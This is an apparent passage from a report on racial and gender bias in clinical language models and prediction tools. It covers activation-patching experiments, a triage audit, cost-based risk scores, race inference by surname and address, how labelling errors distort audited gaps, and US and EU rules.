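Adding or removing a field tests only the field. To test whether decisions depend on what a model has inferred, researchers can alter the internal values directly. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, did this with OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open language model, using a method called activation patching:

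1. They gave the model the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved the internal values it computed for the word "Male" at one layer.
2. They asked it to invent a patient with multiple sclerosis, and replaced the values for the end of the disease's name with the saved ones.
3. They checked whether the invented patient's gender changed.

Before the change, 94% of the invented patients were women, compared with about 76% of real American patients. After Ahsan and colleagues doubled the saved values and inserted them at layer 18, every invented patient was a man. Values taken from the word "prostate" in a request about prostate cancer also worked. Those values also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and other workers, so the model represented gender in much the same way whether the text stated it or implied it.

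Race was harder to change than gender. It was spread over early and middle layers, and altering one layer had a weaker effect. Altering several neighbouring layers at once worked better.

Ahsan and colleagues then tested whether such changes affected medical answers. They took 1,000 accounts of hospital stays by women with anxiety, replaced gendered words with "patient", and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. The model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often with female values inserted than with male values, and 8.25 points more often with Black values than with White ones. The racial gap varied considerably between four wordings of the question. Stating the patient's gender or race in the prompt produced gaps of 3.6 and 4.3 points, respectively, in the same directions.

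This is direct evidence that the answers depended on race and gender, because the notes were the same each time. However, the patch may have changed more than those attributes, since values taken from "The patient is Black" may include other associations with the word. Doubling the values may also create a stronger signal than ordinary text would. The study covered only one fairly small model.

Ahsan and Wallace showed that a single race-related component could strongly influence a model's answers. They also tried removing race from more realistic decisions. They made a Black and a White version of each real note by adding the patient's race, then asked Gemma 2 models about the risk of a specific condition. In the larger model, the odds of answering yes for uterine fibroids were typically 1.7 times as high for the Black version. In the smaller model, they were 1.2 times as high for both cocaine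 abuse and high blood pressure in pregnancy.

They also used 100 scenarios in which every patient should receive pain medication. The smaller model was biased toward treating Black patients and the larger one toward treating White patients. A bias measured in one model therefore does not reliably predict the bias in another, even within the same family.

Switching off every component identified as related to race changed the models' preference for yes over no by at most 2.9% and left most of the gaps between the two versions intact. The information about race was probably spread over other components, some of which also represented illnesses. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race narrowed the gap in four of the five tests. In the test on cocaine abuse, the instruction overcorrected, and the model became more likely to answer yes for White patients.

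### Changing only the patient's gender in triage

The records in *EQUITRIAGE* allow a simpler test that doesn't require access to a model's internals. In their audit, Young and Matthews asked five language models to rate the urgency of emergency cases from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). They gave each model both versions of every paired case, which differed only in the patient's gender and an invented first name, taken from lists matched to the patient's recorded race.

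They also repeated the test after removing names, ages and genders. This made the two descriptions in each pair identical, so any remaining difference in ratings was random variation between runs.

| Model | Pairs with different ratings | Pairs with different ratings after removal | Cases where the woman was rated less urgent, for each case where the man was |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
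| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Young and Matthews treat any disagreement rate above 5% in the original test as evidence that a model is sensitive to gender. The results after gender was removed undermine that reading for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, whose answers to two identical descriptions differed about as often as in the original test, or more often. Only Gemini's rate fell nearly to zero.

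The direction of the differences is better evidence, because random variation should favour neither gender. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent more than twice as often as the man, and the ratio fell to 1.00 after removal. The ratings differed in 12% of pairs. Subtracting the cases against men from those against women leaves a net of about 4 pairs in 100 in which gender worked against the woman. The imbalance was much larger for chest pain, with 91 cases against women and 10 against men.

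Gender can be medically relevant to chest pain, and the audit had no independent evidence that the woman's rating was wrong. But the paper cites research showing that women with heart attacks wait longer for evaluation and receive less treatment than men, so a model that makes women wait even longer is a serious concern. The descriptions also omit much that a triage nurse would notice, such as whether the patient can walk.

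For DeepSeek, changing only the gender gave a ratio of 1.57, while changing only the name, to another of the same gender, gave 1.02, so the model was responding mainly to the stated gender. When Young and Matthews removed the name and gender but kept the age, the ratio was 1.25, which they attribute to age. That is doubtful because they compared each edited description with the original, which still stated the patient's gender and could account for the remaining imbalance.

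A separate check compared how often the hospital had admitted men and women to whom the models gave the same rating. For DeepSeek, the rates differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Misrating about 4 women in 100 by one level would barely change a whole group's admission rate, so an auditor who looked only at admission rates would have missed the bias found in the paired test.

Instructions to be fair had mixed effects. Telling the models to ignore demographics reduced Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 but barely changed DeepSeek's. It also raised the share of pairs with different ratings from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1-Nano. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced all five models' agreement with the nurses' ratings, and Gemini put 93% of patients in the most urgent category.

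### When the target causes the disparity

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the best-known case of racial bias in a medical program, which did not involve inferring race. American health systems used the commercial program to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The study used the risk scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients whose scores were in the top 3%.

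At the threshold for extra help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be considerably sicker to qualify. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The gap arose because the program predicted the cost of a patient's future care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But unequal access to care meant that less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. In the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more chronic illnesses on average, but their care cost only 12% more.

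*Introducing the Team Card* points out that the disparity arose even though race was not an explicit input. Deleting the race field would therefore have changed nothing, and a program that could not infer race could still produce the disparity. Two patients with the same past bills would get similar scores, even if one had small bills because she could not get an appointment.

Checking the program's accuracy by race would not have exposed the problem either. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that such programs can predict costs equally well for Black and White patients and still disadvantage Black patients. It describes a way to compare possible targets, such as total costs and the number of active chronic illnesses, using a sample of only 1,024 patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice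 of inputs affects who receives help in the same case. When the target is skewed, adding inputs can help a program reproduce the skew more exactly.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic Systems' sepsis warning program, which 731 American hospitals use. Across 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The program performed differently in groups with different rates of sepsis, but the study found no major disparity by race, ethnicity or sex beyond those differences.

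The audit compared the groups' AUCs and typical scores, which does not show whether the alerts caught an equal share of each group's cases. The definition of sepsis is also a concern, because it counted patients only if staff had taken a blood or other body fluid sample to test for infection and given antibiotics. If doctors are slower to suspect infection in one group, some of its cases will be missing from the data, and the program will look more accurate for that group than it is. Cost had the same weakness as a prediction target, since both measures reflect the care patients received as well as how ill they were.

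### Whether to give a model the race field

*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* describes growing scrutiny of clinical models that use race. The strongest argument for removing race is that including it can give two patients with identical findings different scores because of an administrative label. That label is sometimes wrong, and its link to illness may reflect past discrimination. The admission experiment supports removing race, since adding it improved the AUC by less than 0.001 and led the network to miss hundreds more admissions of Black patients.

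Defenders of the race field can reply that a model without it can still treat groups unequally, as Adam and colleagues' treatment model did. Removing the field also cannot fix a bad prediction target, as in the cost-based program.

The strongest argument for including race is that omitting it can harm the group the omission is meant to protect. Suppose Black and White patients with the same test results have true risks of 20% and 10%, because of a factor missing from the record. If the groups are equally large, a model without race will estimate a 15% risk for all these patients. If doctors treat patients whose estimated risk is above 18%, none of these Black patients will be treated, although all of them should be.

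This argument depends on the 20% being a real risk of illness and not a product of how the data were collected. If the program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had received race, it could have learned that Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients and lowered Black patients' scores further. Even a real difference in risk may come from something a hospital could measure directly and use instead of race, as in Shah and Patel's lung equations.

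Whether to include race should therefore depend mainly on what the model predicts. If it predicts a cost or a past decision, such as admission, including race can lead the model to repeat unequal treatment, and the case for leaving race out is strong. If it predicts an outcome that doctors can verify independently, such as a death or a biopsy result, a hospital could reasonably train versions with and without race and compare their errors in each group. Licoppe and colleagues suggest that race may be more useful for auditing a model than as an input, though auditing still requires the hospital to have recorded race.

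The case for including sex is stronger, because many test results mean different things in men and women. The invented patient from Boston, a 58-year-old woman, has a creatinine level of 1.1 mg/dL. The 2021 kidney formula that replaced the old one still includes sex. It estimates her kidney function at about 58, which is below the threshold of 60 that doctors use for chronic kidney disease. For a man of the same age with the same creatinine level, the estimate is about 78. A model that received only her creatinine and age could miss her kidney disease.

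## Fairness audits that rely on inferred race or gender

Licoppe and colleagues could compare their networks' errors by race because the Boston database has a race field. Many auditors have far less race data. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Out-of-Pocket Spending for Maternity Care* used the records of a large Massachusetts health insurer, which had self-reported race for 19% of members, and the researchers inferred it for the other 81%. An audit of such data measures gaps between inferred groups, and these gaps can be smaller or larger than the real ones, or even reversed.

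### What an audit compares

Suppose a program flags patients for extra care, and an auditor later learns which patients became ill. Group A has 800 patients and group B has 200.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 40 |
| Became ill | 200 | 50 |
| Became ill and had been flagged | 150 | 30 |
| Selection rate (flagged / all patients) | 30% | 20% |
| False negative rate (ill but not flagged / all ill) | 25% | 40% |
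| Flags that were right (ill and flagged / all flagged) | 62.5% | 75% |

The selection rates differ by 10 points, and better health in group B doesn't explain the gap, because a quarter of each group became ill. The false negative rate shows the harm more directly, since the program missed 40% of the ill patients in group B and 25% in group A. The last row is a rough check of calibration, which means that the same score implies the same risk in every group. Flagged patients in group B became ill more often than those in group A, which suggests that patients in group B had to be sicker to be flagged, as Black patients did in the program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

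When groups become ill at different rates, an imperfect program generally cannot have both equal error rates and equal calibration across groups. The auditor has to choose which measure to compare, and if missed patients go home untreated, the false negative rate is the natural choice.

### What to do when the race field is blank

The best remedy is to ask patients, but that is slow, some decline, and past patients are hard to reach. Linking to another source, as Ouyang and colleagues did with the census, requires names and legal permission. Dropping patients without a race entry is easy but can understate gaps, according to Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*

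The usual way to infer race is BISG, the surname and address method. It combines two sets of census figures using Bayes' rule:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / (the same product added up over all races)

P(area | race) is the share of all Americans of that race who live in the area. Cheng and colleagues give the inputs for the surname Smith and for one small census area in Nebraska. The last column shows the formula's result for those inputs.

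| Group | Share of people named Smith | Members living in the area, per million nationwide | BISG estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70.9% | 5.1 | 79% |
| Black | 23.1% | 0.13 | 0.7% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.9% | 89 | 18% |
| Hispanic | 2.4% | 0.46 | 0.2% |
| Other | 2.2% | 5.0 | 2.4% |

The address almost rules out that this Smith is Black and makes them about 20 times as likely to be American Indian. A common extension, BIFSG, also multiplies by the share of each group that has the person's first name. For a Michael Smith at this address, the estimated probability of being White rises to 87%.

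The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) gives the counterexample that Asian Americans named Gupta are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. The census surname list also omits names shared by fewer than 100 people, leaving about 160,000 names in the 2010 version, according to *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*.

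Other countries often lack such tables. *ℓBISG* (2026) replaces them with lists of names typical of each group. It did as well as standard BISG on voter files from Florida and North Carolina, and its developers also used it to predict religious sect in Lebanon. In Ontario, *Surname lists to identify South Asian and Chinese ethnicity from secondary data* compared a cruder method, plain surname lists, with survey answers. The lists identified 899 of 1,129 Chinese respondents but only 654 of 1,400 South Asian respondents, mainly because the researchers had left out surnames that other groups share.

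### How labelling errors shrink a gap

Suppose the auditor of the invented program has no race field and uses a classifier that correctly labels 60% of group B and mislabels 10% of group A as B. Suppose also that the mislabelled patients are flagged at the same rate as the rest of their true group.

| Inferred label | Patients really in A | Patients really in B | Flagged | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
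| A | 720 (216 flagged) | 80 (16 flagged) | 232 of 800 | 29% |
| B | 80 (24 flagged) | 120 (24 flagged) | 48 of 200 | 24% |

The auditor measures a gap of 5 points where the truth is 10. Each inferred group is a mixture, so its rate moves toward that of the other group. With two groups, the measured gap is

true gap × (share of A labels that are right + share of B labels that are right − 1)

which is 10 × (0.9 + 0.6 − 1), or 5. The gap in false negative rates also halves, from 15 points to 7.5. The classifier labels 84% of all patients correctly, so a respectable accuracy is no protection.

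The same formula implies that audits by recorded sex distort gaps much less. If 99% of the labels for both men and women are right, a 10-point gap appears as 9.8 points.

An auditor who knows how often the labels are right can divide the measured gap by the factor in brackets to recover the true gap. This works only if the labeling errors are unrelated to who gets flagged.

### When errors depend on the outcome

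Keep the same classifier and the same true rates, and change only which patients it mislabels.

| Flagged among the 80 A patients labelled B | Flagged among the 80 B patients labelled A | Rate for label A | Rate for label B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 16 | 29% | 24% | 5 points |
| 8 | 24 | 32% | 12% | 20 points |
| 40 | 8 | 26% | 36% | −10 points |

In the second row, the measured gap is twice the true one. This could happen if the classifier associates group B with having few medical visits. It would then mislabel A patients who rarely see a doctor as B, and B patients with long records as A. A program that relies on past visits would seldom flag the first group and would often flag the second.

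In the third row, the classifier might associate group B with high blood pressure, which also makes the program more likely to flag a patient. The classifier then mislabels A patients with high blood pressure as B and misses healthy B patients, so group B appears to receive more help than group A.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, found both effects in real data. They took 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who state their race when they register, and assigned each one the average car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age and gender. They compared the groups' premiums using self-reported race and using the most likely race from BIFSG. The figures are extra dollars a month compared with White voters. The middle column shows the effect of mixing the groups alone, assuming errors are unrelated to price.

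| Group | Self-reported race | Effect of mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |

About 22% of the voters whom BIFSG labelled Black were White. Mixing the two groups would by itself have cut the premium gap for Black voters by a third, but the measured gap rose by 29%. The method tends to mislabel White people who live in mostly Black areas, where premiums are probably higher. After adjusting for age, gender and the area's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with inferred race ($2.27) than with self-reported race ($1.74).

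### Assigning one race or weighting by probability

An auditor who has patients' race probabilities can assign each patient their most likely race, which is called thresholding. The alternative is weighting, in which a patient with a 70% chance of belonging to group A and a 30% chance of belonging to B counts as 0.7 of a person in A's average and 0.3 in B's.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) works out the errors of both methods. In its example, a lender receives 100 applications from a rich neighbourhood and 100 from a poor one. Group A makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, and the auditor knows only where applicants live. The first two lending rules come from the paper, and this report adds the third rule and the weighted results.

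| Lending rule | True gap | Thresholding | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone in the rich area, no one in the poor one | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Rich area: A 70%, B 80%. Poor area: A 20%, B 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Rich area: A 80%, B 70%. Poor area: A 30%, B 20% | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

Thresholding labels everyone in the rich area A and everyone in the poor one B, so it turns a difference between neighbourhoods into a difference between races. Weighting avoids this mistake but assumes that neighbours have the same chance of approval whatever their race. Its error in a group's approval rate is

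− (average covariance, within neighbourhoods, between belonging to the group and being approved) / (group's share of all applicants)

If a fraction *p* of a neighbourhood belongs to the group, and the group's approval rate is *d* higher than that of everyone else there, the covariance in that neighbourhood is *p*(1 − *p*)*d*. In the third example this is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.021 in both neighbourhoods. Group A is half of all applicants, so its measured approval rate is too low by 0.021 / 0.5 = 0.042, or 4.2 percentage points, at 60.8% instead of 65%. Group B's is too high by the same amount.

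Weighting therefore understates a gap when the disadvantaged group does worse than its own neighbours, which is the case auditors worry about most. Chen and colleagues inferred race from census tracts for about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 and saw the same pattern. Thresholding exaggerated the gaps and weighting understated them. Raising the probability required to assign a race from 50% to 90% made the exaggeration worse and left 63% of applicants without a label.

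Weighting by race probability gives the right selection rates for medical software if the race predictor receives every input that the audited program uses and its probabilities are right for these patients. The program's flag depends only on those inputs, so patients with the same inputs get the same flag whatever their race. This argument does not cover false negatives, because the inputs do not determine who becomes ill.

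### Correcting the gap

McCartan and colleagues instead assume that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area. Under this assumption, their method, BIRDiE, uses surnames to estimate the outcome rate for each racial group.

A simplified example has one area and two equally common surnames. For the first surname, 80% of people belong to group B and 22% are flagged. For the second, 20% belong to B and 28% are flagged. If surnames matter only through race, then

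0.8 × B's rate + 0.2 × A's rate = 22%

0.2 × B's rate + 0.8 × A's rate = 28%

The only solution is 20% for B and 30% for A. Weighting would have given 23.2% and 26.8%, a gap of 3.6 points instead of 10. BIRDiE extends this to thousands of surnames and many areas at once.

In the North Carolina voter file, the true gap in Democratic registration between White and Black voters was 54.6 percentage points. The standard method estimated a gap of 24.1 points, while BIRDiE estimated 48.5 points from the same race probabilities.

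The surname assumption fails if decision-makers discriminate by name or if a broad racial category combines groups with different names and different health. For example, Indian and Vietnamese patients are both "Asian", so if their diabetes rates differ, surnames will predict diabetes within that category. De-identified hospital records have no surnames, and diagnosis codes are poor substitutes because a diabetes code is related to a patient's outcome even among patients of the same race.

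### Bounding the gap

The auditor can also avoid such assumptions and calculate the range of gaps consistent with the data. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, proved that however many records the auditor has, proxies for race cannot determine the exact gap unless they perfectly predict race or the outcomes.

Among patients with the same clues, suppose a share *p* belongs to group B and a share *f* is flagged. The share who are both in B and flagged is at least the larger of 0 and *p* + *f* − 1, and at most the smaller of *p* and *f*. Adding up these limits over all the clues gives the lowest and highest possible flag rates for B. The remaining flagged patients belong to A.

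In the invented audit, 80 of the 800 patients labelled A and 120 of the 200 labelled B really belong to B. Anywhere from 0 to 128 of the 200 patients who really belong to B could have been flagged, so the true gap could be from 35 points in favour of A to 45 points in favour of B. A classifier that mislabelled only ten patients in each group would narrow this range to between 3 and 16 points in favour of A, which is enough to show that a gap exists.

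Kallus and colleagues found the same contrast in practice. In mortgage data, inferring race from location and income left a wide range of possible disparities. For doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, genetic data that predicted race closely gave a narrow range. Bounds are therefore most useful as a warning. If the data support any disparity from −45 to 35 points, a single estimate of 5 points depends almost entirely on the auditor's assumptions.

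### How well race can be inferred in health records

Cheng and colleagues tested race inference on 5.18 million American primary-care patients whose race was recorded. They gave a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the name and address probabilities that BIFSG uses. They then added other inputs, including age, insurance, vital signs, 1,000 diagnosis codes and 55 types of procedure, for a total of up to 1,232. They trained the forests on 80% of the patients and tested them on the rest.

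| Recorded race | Share of patients | Found using names and addresses | Found using all data | Labels that were right, using all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 75.5% | 95.8% | 96.8% | 90.3% |
| Hispanic | 12.6% | 83.6% | 83.4% | 87.0% |
| Black | 9.0% | 40.1% | 44.2% | 78.8% |
| Asian | 2.2% | 72.2% | 72.9% | 84.1% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.5% | 3.7% | 7.3% | 86.5% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 0.2% | 7.0% | 7.4% | 66.5% |

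Standard BIFSG, which was not trained on patient data, correctly identified 37% of Black patients and 5% of American Indian patients. The random forest had an overall accuracy of 88.1% using names and addresses, and 89.2% when all the other features were added. Labeling every patient "White" would have been 75.5% accurate.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that health data add little to names and addresses. The random forests they trained on health and demographic data alone did worse than names and addresses. This does not contradict RIDDLE, which predicted race from thousands of codes well above chance, because Cheng and colleagues mainly measured what the codes add once a name is known. They also left out free-text notes.

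The figures for Black patients are the most worrying for audits. If the errors were unrelated to the outcome, an audit would measure a 10-point gap between Black patients and everyone else as about 7 points. The test also covered only patients whose race the clinics had recorded, while an audit needs estimates for patients with no recorded race, who may differ.

### Circularity in clinical data

An auditor of de-identified hospital data has only clinical clues to patients' race or gender, and these overlap with the outcomes under audit. Suppose a developer trains a race predictor at a hospital where half the patients belong to group A and half to group B, and 30% of group A and 50% of group B have high blood pressure. In the extreme case where high blood pressure is the only clue, a patient who has it has a 62.5% chance of being in group B, and a patient without it has a 41.7% chance.

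An auditor then uses the predictor at a second hospital, where the two groups are the same size and 40% of each has high blood pressure. Of every 1,000 patients, weighting counts the 400 with the diagnosis as 250 in B and 150 in A, and the 600 without it as 250 in B and 350 in A. The auditor therefore finds high blood pressure in 50% of B and 30% of A, the same gap as at the first hospital, although the second hospital has none. Thresholding is worse, since it assigns every patient who has the diagnosis to B and everyone else to A, which produces a gap of 100 points.

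The problem affects more than audits of diagnoses. If the audited program gives high blood pressure a large weight when it flags patients, the false difference in blood pressure will carry over into the flags.

Leaving out the related codes removes the circularity but brings back the shrinkage. In theory, it is better to keep them, because weighting is unbiased when the predictor takes account of the outcome and its probabilities are right for the patients under audit. Nobody can confirm that the probabilities are right without recorded race for a sample of those patients. With such a sample, the auditor could train the predictor on the same hospital's data or compare the groups within the sample.

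Cheng and colleagues faced this problem when they estimated how common asthma and obesity were in two groups. They withheld all diagnosis and procedure codes from the predictor because those codes included both conditions. The table gives cases per 10,000 patients, calculated with weighting.

| Condition and group | Recorded race | Inferred from names and addresses | Inferred with other health data added |
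|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, Asian | 689 | 621 | 636 |
| Asthma, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 1,363 | 1,587 | 1,579 |
| Obesity, Asian | 845 | 799 | 791 |
| Obesity, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 1,697 | 1,379 | 1,577 |

Using names and addresses, the method overstated the gap in asthma between two groups by 43% and understated their gap in obesity by 32%. Adding other health data cut the error for obesity to 8%. That improvement may be circular, since the added data included body mass index, which doctors use to define obesity. The link the method borrowed from the training patients held for the test patients because both came from the same clinics.

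An auditor who has names and addresses can avoid most of this by inferring race without health data, which added little to the accuracy of race labels.

Gender identity raises a similar problem. The diagnosis codes that identified 34% of transgender patients in the veterans' study exist only for people who discussed their gender identity with a doctor. An audit of access to care that relied on those codes would leave out patients who had avoided doctors.

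### Small groups and combinations of race and gender

Under this formula, measured gaps shrink most for small groups. In the earlier example of a group making up 3% of patients, only about 10% of the flags were correct. A true gap of 10 points would appear as less than 1 point, and the auditor would probably conclude that there was no problem.

*Racial and ethnic disparities in workers' compensation claims rates* used BISG on claims in Washington State. It added up probabilities instead of assigning a race to each record, which BISG is not designed to do. It reported no results for American Indian or multiracial workers because the method is less reliable for them. Withholding unreliable figures is sensible, but it leaves those workers out of the audit.

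Poor race and ethnicity labels can hide serious harm. Kidane Gebremeskel and colleagues cite research in 24 US states and Puerto Rico in which existing datasets had misclassified over 80% of people who described themselves as American Indian or Alaska Native. They also cite Scottish health records in which poor ethnicity data hid a 68% higher risk from COVID-19 among White Gypsy/Travellers.

Even with correct labels, an error rate based on a few patients is very uncertain, as with the seven Asian patients in the earlier test set. Pooling data from several years or hospitals helps more than a better classifier would.

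Auditing combinations of race and gender makes the groups even smaller, but auditing each attribute separately can miss a large gap. Suppose a program misses 40% of ill Black women, 40% of ill White men, 20% of ill Black men and 20% of ill White women, and each group has the same number of ill patients. The false negative rate is then 30% for Black patients, White patients, men and women.

Errors in inferred race can further distort an audit because they can differ by gender. Cheng and colleagues cite validation studies in which BISG and its variants were less accurate for women. If labelling errors shrank the same 10-point racial gap to 6 points among men and 4 among women, an auditor might wrongly direct help to men.

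### Whether auditors should infer race

The main argument for inference is that disparities otherwise go unmeasured, and a hospital could then use its lack of race data as a defence. Cheng and colleagues also argue that using race to measure disparities differs from using it to make decisions about individuals, and support only the first. Names and addresses need not leave the hospital, and the auditor can publish only group totals.

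Opponents point out that patients did not agree to have their race or gender inferred. An ethics board waived informed consent for Cheng and colleagues' study, which is routine when contacting millions of past patients is impractical. Some of those patients may have chosen not to state their race, and inferring it overrides that choice. Inference also treats race as something a computer can read off a person, and it is most likely to erase people in small or mixed groups.

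The strongest practical objection to these audits is that a wrong audit can be worse than none. US regulators used BISG in a case against the car lender Ally Bank that led to a $98 million settlement, and critics called such methods "junk science". In a hospital, errors may be more likely to shrink a real gap than to exaggerate one, so the audit could wrongly clear the software.

Many published studies don't give readers enough information to judge this risk. *Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Natural Language Processing* (Anadria, Giachanou and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 24 studies that checked clinical text software for bias. Most did not report how the group labels were produced.

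Inference seems justified when a hospital cannot obtain race any other way, keeps the estimates out of patients' files, and can check them against the stated race of some patients. The last condition matters most, because without it the auditor cannot tell which of the distortions above is affecting the audit. *IDEAL*, a New York project on race and ethnicity data, is testing BISG and surname lists this way on patient records. Its team regards neither as a replacement for asking patients.

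### What the rules require or permit

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in federally funded health programmes. A 2024 regulation applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which range from AI models to paper flowcharts. Since May 2025, hospitals and other covered organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each.

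That duty depends on a tool's inputs, so it appears not to cover a model that has no race field but has learned to infer race from other data. The general ban still applies to such a model. The regulation does not prescribe an audit method or require hospitals to infer missing race data.

Federal certification rules for health record software rely on disclosure instead. Under a rule published in January 2024, developers that supply predictive tools with certified software must let users see whether the tool uses race or sex, how the developer checked it for fairness and, where available, the results. The rule doesn't set a fairness standard that tools must meet. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these disclosure requirements.

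The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems, which include much medical software, to examine their data for bias. Article 10(5) lets them process sensitive data such as race to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must restrict access to the sensitive data, not share it with others, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. As under the GDPR, inferred race probably counts as sensitive data.

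In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, and postponing the high-risk rules. Because changes have been proposed on both sides of the Atlantic, an auditor needs to check which rules are in force before collecting or inferring any data.
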